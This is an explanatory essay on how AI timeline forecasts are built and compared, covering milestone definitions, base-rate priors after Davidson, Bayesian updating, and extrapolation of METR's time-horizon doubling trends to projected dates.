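# Weighing multi-step arguments against observed trends in AI timeline forecasts

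## What an AI timeline forecast states and what it rests on

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a company's programmers or outperforming people at every job. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, begins its history of these estimates with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. That same year the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029, and he has kept to it since. Today's forecasters include AI companies, academic survey teams and online prediction platforms.

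The dates in AI timeline forecasts differ by decades, partly because people disagree about AI. They also differ because people forecast different events under similar names, or take different numbers from the same forecast.

### One forecast, several dates

A forecaster who says "2031" usually has in mind a probability distribution, a set of probabilities spread over all possible dates and adding up to 100%. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she spreads her probabilities as follows for a milestone that AI has not yet reached.

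| The milestone arrives in | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 12% | 38% |
| 2030 | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 52% |
| 2032 to 2060, spread thinly | 38% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her most likely single year is 2028, but she sees only a 26% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of that year. Her median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2031. Her 10th percentile, the date by which she sees a one in ten chance, is the end of 2027, and her 90th is 2060. A journalist could quote any one of these dates accurately, and each would give readers a different idea of what she thinks.

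Published forecasts often have this lopsided shape. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has since revised the dates, but his most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile 2027, and his 90th after 2050. Ord worries that anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

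It also matters whether a distribution comes straight from a model or includes the forecaster's own corrections. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved a model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors in the model and possible shortages of training data.

### The milestones

Seven milestones recur in the debate. Three are the AI Futures Project's terms, and two of those concern automating AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder by what a company would choose to do, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher the same way. The broader terms are mostly older, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation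 RAND, collects many of their definitions. The table lists the milestones roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | Rough test |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for software work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
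| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across most cognitive work; exact definitions vary |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines without human help do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every human occupation completely |
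| Transformative AI | AI changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |

The order of the lower milestones is fairly firm. Under the AI Futures Project's formal definitions, a SAR must qualify as an AC and also match the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. A SAR can still be useless at law or accounting, whereas TED-AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

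Further up, the order depends on the wording, because HLMI has two definitions and Sarma and colleagues use both. In an older survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, which requires lower-quality work than TED-AI does. In their large surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues ask about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar, since "every task" includes physical work and the machines must also cost less.

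AGI is the least stable term. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, pointing to useful cognitive work the model could not yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, uses a much stricter definition. It requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because definitions differ this much, two people could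 agree about everything AI will do in the next fifteen years and still give AGI dates a decade apart.

Transformative AI is last in the table because no other place suited it better. The term refers to an effect on the world, which could come from systems much less capable than TED-AI or arrive long after TED-AI. Sarma and colleagues mention that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. They add that software spreads faster, citing ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. They say that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

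Different dates do not necessarily mean that forecasts disagree. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues account for the difference by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. That explanation looks doubtful, because the AI Futures Project gives the wording as occupations becoming "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. Much of the gap probably comes from the phrasing of the questions.

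Forecasts of different milestones can be compared to a limited extent when one milestone includes another. If TED-AI would be able to do a SAR's job, nobody can consistently give TED-AI by 2030 a higher probability than SAR by 2030. A median of 2027 for SAR and one of 2047 for HLMI can both be correct, but together they imply a gap of roughly twenty years between automated AI research and machines that outperform humans at every task. People who expect automated researchers to build much better successors within months would reject that pair of dates, while people who expect long delays from robots, factories and regulation could accept it.

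Forecasts also depend on conditions, which people tend to omit when quoting them. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no serious supply chain disruption. Someone who shared their view of the technology but assigned a substantial probability to a war or a pause would forecast a later date.

Forecasts current in late 2026 ranged from 2027 to 2050, but for different milestones. Lifland and colleagues expected a SAR in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that at somewhat under 50%, and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The autumn medians on the forecasting platform Metaculus were September 2027 for a first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for a first general AI, the latter with a range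 from March 2028 to October 2036. Ord's median was 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, answering in the spring, gave 2050 for their strict version of AGI.

### Trends, arguments and surveys

Forecasters support their dates with measured trends, multi-step arguments or expert surveys. Using a trend requires a series of dated measurements and a threshold that represents the milestone. A multi-step argument requires a list of events that must all happen, with a probability for each. An expert survey collects the judgements of people who know the field.

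Proponents of near-term advanced AI are best known for citing trends, above all the trend in time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to figures in Sarma and colleagues, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Getting from that line to a date takes several further assumptions. The forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and Kokotajlo has wondered whether the answer is a month or a hundred years. In early 2026 he cut his own estimate from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecaster also has to estimate whether successive doublings get easier, how much AI already speeds up AI research, and whether the supply of chips and money will keep growing. The AI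 Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These guesses greatly affect the forecast date. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the organisation that measures time horizons, changing just the assumption about successive doublings can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

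Forecasts of milestones beyond coding rest on longer, multi-step arguments, even when the first step comes from a graph. In a common version, which Hastings-Woodhouse describes in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, AI automates AI research, the automated researchers improve AI quickly, and the improved AI overcomes whatever obstacles remain.

Sceptics often list the requirements for advanced AI, such as better algorithms, enough chips and no war that cuts off supply, and multiply their probabilities to get a small number. They also cite data, much of it about real work. Hastings-Woodhouse reports their objection that the time-horizon tests covered only software engineering, where success is easy to check, while ordinary jobs consist of overlapping tasks that depend on context an AI lacks. Sceptics also cite a study that found the biggest past advances in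 algorithms needed large increases in computing hardware. If that pattern holds, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make slower progress than proponents expect.

Both sides also quote the surveys of AI researchers, in which the median date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Proponents stress the thirteen-year shift in a single year, while sceptics stress that even the later survey put the date more than two decades away. Neither reading is wrong. Readers can tell little about how good a forecast is from the method the forecaster prefers, so it is more useful to check which of the forecast's inputs somebody has measured.

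### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It enters whenever a forecast depends on two things both occurring:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 is conditional in this way. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 assuming this happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This is approximate because medians taken across a panel do not multiply exactly. It would therefore be wrong to report that these experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050.

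The second factor in the formula can differ greatly from the probability of B on its own. For example, a forecaster may doubt that AI will do most legal work by 2035, but doubt it much less if they assume that AI has taken over AI research by 2030.

Bayes' rule describes how far a new observation should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

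The prior is the probability assigned before the observation. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. An observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change their probabilities, even if it looks impressive.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a SAR arrives by the end of 2028. A report then appears that AI research is speeding up, and she thinks such a report is three times as likely if a SAR will arrive by then as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%. A colleague who interprets the report the same way but started at 2% ends up at about 6%, so their remaining disagreement comes entirely from their different priors.

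## Setting a starting probability from base rates

One way to choose a prior is to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. The forecaster first estimates what probability would have been reasonable before looking at any AI system, then updates it using the evidence about AI.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest method uses only a record of past attempts, without any comparable cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one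 imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

AI's record consists of failures. The usual starting date for the field is 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College, and AGI was among its central aims from the beginning. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. By the end of 2026 the field had worked for 70 years without building it, so Laplace's rule gives 2027 a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is

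71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

which leaves about 12% for success by the end of 2036.

The rule starts from an absurd probability, even if the 12% it eventually reaches may not sound outlandish. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time, even when nothing about AI changes. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if each attempt lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month.

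### Replacing the 50%

Davidson, who wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the chance that the first year of work succeeds. He calls this the first-trial probability. If it is p, and n years have failed, then

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Setting p to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers about 1/300, which is equivalent to saying in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years. After 70 failures, the probability of AGI is 1/370 for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten. The table applies the formula to other values of p.

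| First-trial probability | Chance in the first ten years, 1957 to 1966 | Chance in the next ten years, 2027 to 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The choice of p changes the table's final column by a factor of almost forty. Seventy years of failure bring an extreme optimist down from 91% to 12%, but they hardly affect someone who started at 1/1000. Sceptics sometimes argue that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long and failed, but anyone whose prior for the next decade is below 1% is therefore relying mostly on a belief that AGI was extremely hard in the first place. The failures do count against high confidence in an early date, and nobody using this method can get much above 12% without other evidence.

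The forecaster must also choose how quickly to learn from failure. In the general version of the formula, n is divided by a number v, and a smaller v makes each failure count for more. If p is 1/100 and a century of work fails, next year's chance drops to 1/200 with v at 1 and to 1/1100 with v at 0.1. Davidson considers the second drop an overreaction, since someone who gave each year a 1% chance shouldn't be very surprised by a century without success. He favours values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range v matters much less than p.

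The starting date also matters less than one might expect, because technology moved slowly for most of history. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so someone could start counting in 5000 BC and include thousands of years without success. But when Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 add up to only 139 modern years.

### Counting researchers or computing power

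Counting calendar years gives 1960, when hardly anyone worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires.

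Both quantities were growing quickly when he wrote, so a large share of the trials fell in the years just ahead. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11% a year for two decades, compared with 4.3% for the effective number of researchers in all American research. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He also expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, the estimated cost of OpenAI's GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion.

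As of the end of 2020, Davidson put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 4% when counting attempts in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computing power. The last figure is higher partly because he gave half the weight to the idea that serious attempts began only when researchers could afford roughly as much computation as a human brain performs, which excludes most of the earlier failures from the count.

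To combine the three, he gave each the same initial weight, put 10% on AGI being impossible, and then shifted weight away from the versions that had made AGI by 2020 look likely. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more aggressive ones gave 18% and 35%. He found these bounds reasonable but stresses that the inputs are highly subjective.

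Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Of his figures, this one best matches the present situation. The estimate fell by almost half over five years in which AI improved enormously, because the calculation accounts only for the growth of the inputs and the absence of AGI.

### Choosing a reference class

Davidson gets the value 1/300 by comparing AGI with other inventions and discoveries. A group of comparable cases is called a reference class, and different classes suggest different values of p.

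He gives most weight to ambitious research goals, since AI is a serious scientific field openly trying to build AGI. His eleven examples of success took a median of 75 years, which would suggest a p of about 1/75 if the list didn't leave out fields that never succeeded. Allowing for those, his cautious estimate is 1/300, or a 25% chance in the first century of work. His optimistic estimate is 1/50 and his lower limit 1/3000. These values give a 0.3% to 8% chance of AGI in the coming decade, a wide range even for the class he trusts most. The estimate also depends on which goals one counts. The report's reviewers suggested immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would all lower it.

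AGI cannot be more likely than a transformative development of any kind, and such developments are rare, so their frequency sets an upper limit on its probability. Davidson assumes that history contains two of them and that they are more likely in years of faster technological progress. From this he derives a p below 1/130, which means less than 5% for the next decade. Two cases are very few, and it is debatable whether either had an impact comparable to AGI's. As a rougher check, he considers the perhaps ten transformative technologies that scientists and engineers were pursuing in 2020. Giving each a p above 1/100 would predict more breakthroughs per decade than he finds believable.

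The best data come from mathematics. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, checked them again in 2020, and estimated that a notable conjecture has an even chance of being settled within about 100 years. Davidson uses a yearly chance of 1/170, and setting p to that value gives a probability of 4% for the next decade. He considers this class the least informative of the four he uses, because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

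The rate changed in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372, or roughly 230, were full solutions. At the earlier rate of 1/170 a year, mathematicians would settle only about 24 problems out of 4,000 in a whole year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the months around that release, when an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models also proved the Riemann hypothesis.

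It is cleaner to keep 1/170 as the prior and use the proofs to update it. That figure measured how fast people solved problems. A much higher prior based on the proofs would already reflect AI progress, so a forecaster who later treated the same proofs as evidence would count them twice.

The reference class sceptics use most readily is failed predictions of AI, such as Moravec's date of 2010. Taken literally, the class implies that any near date is almost certainly wrong. But until AGI arrives, every prediction of it that has come due must have failed, so the class could not have contained a success. It mostly repeats the 70 failures that the formula already includes. It does provide some evidence about forecasters, although perhaps less than people assume. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky quotes a historical review that places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and concludes that people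 commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions of that period contained. The class is a reason to distrust confident dates, but I doubt anyone could derive a yearly probability from it.

There is no formula for choosing between these classes. Davidson weighed his by judgement, settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought others' numbers could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more.

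### From the prior to a forecast

One objection to these priors is that they ignore nearly everything people know about AI, including what the systems can do, how fast they are improving and what the people building them expect. Davidson accepts that a prior can be useless when better evidence exists, and gives the example of forecasting the next iPhone's release after Apple has announced the date. AI has no announced date, but there is far more direct evidence about it now than in 2021.

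Another objection is to the model itself, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, like tosses of a coin whose bias stays the same. In research, the chance of success changes because later work builds on earlier work, and nobody was going to build AGI in 1957. In response, Davidson simulated a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, keeping the overall chance of success in the first century the same. The yearly chance started much lower, but after about 50 years the two versions agreed to within a factor of two. They agree because neither includes any information about how many steps remain. Someone who believes several hard steps are left could defend a much lower number, but only by using evidence that the prior deliberately excludes.

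The reply to the first objection is that the prior is only a starting point. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on the field's inputs and on whether AGI exists. That person's estimate gives the forecaster something to revise, and makes it harder to begin at one in a million because AGI sounds fantastic, or at 50% because nobody knows. Karnofsky goes further and uses such priors to argue about which side has the burden of proof, which is a separate question.

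How much revising would it take? Suppose a forecaster starts with a 3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, close to the result for a p of 1/300. Her odds are 3 to 97. To reach 50%, or even odds, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of

97 ÷ 3 ≈ 32

Five independent observations would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, since 2⁵ is 32. She would need a ratio of only about 7 if she started from Laplace's 12%, and about 300 if she started from a p of 1/3000. But the observations have to be independent. Five test scores that all rise because a company released one better model are closer to one observation than to five.

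## Extending a measured trend to a date

Forecasters most often use trends as evidence to revise a prior about AI, and they usually choose METR's time horizon. Its data go back to 2019, and it is measured in hours of human work, which are easier to relate to a job than test scores are.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of 170 computer tasks. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. They measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is less affected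 by a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average is. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a falling curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and zero into 50%. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%, and β determines how far apart the two horizons are.

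Suppose a model's 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. Its odds of success are then 4 to 1 on a two-hour task and 1 to 1 on a ten-hour task, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8. The same curve gives the model a 36% chance of success on a 20-hour task and a 20% chance on a 50-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, treats the full curve as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon.

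The hours measure how hard a task is for people. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks varies. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

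The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on that plot means a constant doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025, doubling nearly twelve times in six years.

### How quickly the horizon has doubled

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They noted that o3 lay above the trend line. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) mentioned a possible acceleration to a four-month doubling time during 2024.

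In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times from the old and new sets.

| Models included in the fit | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
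| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster in the later years whichever set of tasks METR uses. The new set also makes the trend line steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks far longer than the earlier ones, and that models did worse on work that called for judgement. The new figure is about 109 days, the same as the original tasks gave for models since 2024.

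METR's estimates of individual horizons are much less certain than its estimates of doubling times. The table gives the January figures and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) quoted in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
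| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the models were failing fewer and fewer of METR's tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it had few very long ones. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks.

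Forecasters can tolerate some of this error, because if METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, all the horizons are too high but the slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope.

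### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and the time needed to reach a chosen horizon H is

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. This example starts from 16 hours in March 2026, the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure reliably. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings away.

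| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 months (since 2024, enlarged set) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, enlarged set) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months (since 2019) | March 2028 | April 2030 |

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-month about 12 months after the starting point and a work-year after about 25 months. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches them after about 24 and 49 months. The two rates already give different horizons for the present, roughly 90 and 39 hours in December 2026.

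In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon would reach one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slowest row of the table now gives a date just before that range, because models have improved faster than the original trend. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached 4.9 hours by February 2026, below the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

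### Choices that move the date

The table shows how much the forecast date depends on which years the forecaster fits. Fitting only recent models makes sense if something lasting changed around 2024. The most likely change is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found accelerations in three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The longer record is the better choice if the recent speed-up was temporary. It also contains more models, so one unusual release changes the slope less.

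Other choices change the number of doublings left. This table converts each into months.

| Change to the forecast | Extra doublings | Delay if d = 3.6 | Delay if d = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require 80% success, with an 80% horizon one fifth as long | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Require 80% success, with an 80% horizon one fourteenth as long | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| Require a work-year instead of a work-month | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
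| Require 100 work-years instead of a work-month | 10.2 | 37 months | 72 months |
| Start from 5.3 hours instead of 66 | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |

The required success rate should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A 50% success rate may be enough when a programmer can test the result and try again, but few employers would accept it from an agent that moves money. In the 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate. Ord calculated from this, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that AI can do a task 80% of the time about 14 months after it can do it half the time.

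That lag may no longer be stable. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The 50% figure was slightly above trend, while the 80% figure was on trend or slightly below it. Readers discussing the essay *METR Time Horizons* suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too. If they are right, the 80% series is safer to extend, even for a forecaster who would accept 50% success.

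Choosing the horizon that represents the milestone is mostly guesswork. Kokotajlo's range for the Automated Coder runs from a month to a hundred years, which exponential growth covers in three years at the fast rate and six at the slow one. A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold by a factor of ten should therefore worry at least as much about the doubling time.

The projected date also depends on the shape of the curve. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows faster than any exponential, and the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. People who expect faster growth argue that an AI able to plan and correct itself over several weeks already has most of the skills it needs to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's essay replied that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well is still far from being able to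 guide a huge project for years.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the horizon reaches a work-year after about 36 months instead of 49. If the first takes 3.6 months, it does so after 19 instead of 25. The horizon reaches a work-month only one to three months sooner, so a forecaster interested in near milestones can mostly ignore the dispute. It matters a great deal for distant milestones because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after 70 months in the slow case or 36 in the fast one.

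### When trends bend

A trend lasts as long as its causes do. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from roughly threefold before, and attributes much of the change to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of all computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time suggests that no large slowdown had happened yet, although a line fitted across several years would barely change if one had begun in the last few months.

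Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if computing power itself grew more slowly. In their model the horizon Y depends on the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

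The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. If E grows steadily, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times E's rate. Both horizons and computing power grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires F to be a power law, so each doubling of effective computing power multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

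One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays the higher threshold more because more of its doublings come after the slowdown begins. The calculation above shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With seven-month doublings from March 2026, the horizon passes a work-month before 2029, so halving the growth rate at the end of 2028 would not affect that date. The horizon would still be 2.3 doublings short of a work-year, and those doublings would take 32 months instead of 16, moving the work-year date from April 2030 to the summer of 2031.

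Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law behind the seven-year figure on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while the computing power varies. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training, but the curve flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the test decisive. The years since 2024 are a bigger problem for the model. If horizons began growing faster without a matching rise in the growth of computing power, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, the multiple is not fixed.

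The model also assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. That rules out AI systems speeding up AI research on existing chips, which is what people with the shortest timelines expect. The seven years are best read as the delay if growth in computing budgets slows as projected and automated research does little to compensate.

### How far forward to go

Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is to extend a trend as far forward as it reaches back. The horizon series covers about seven years, so the rule would extend it to around 2033, beyond every date in the table of doubling times. The rule would extend the faster trend since 2024 only to about 2029. At 3.6 months per doubling, the work-year horizon falls within that range, but the hundred-year horizon would not arrive until April 2030.

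Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough justification for extending a trend as far forward as it has already lasted. If a trend has held in each of seven years and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it holds for the next seven is 8/15, or 53%. A forecaster who extends the trend that far should therefore still reserve nearly half of her probability for a break before then.

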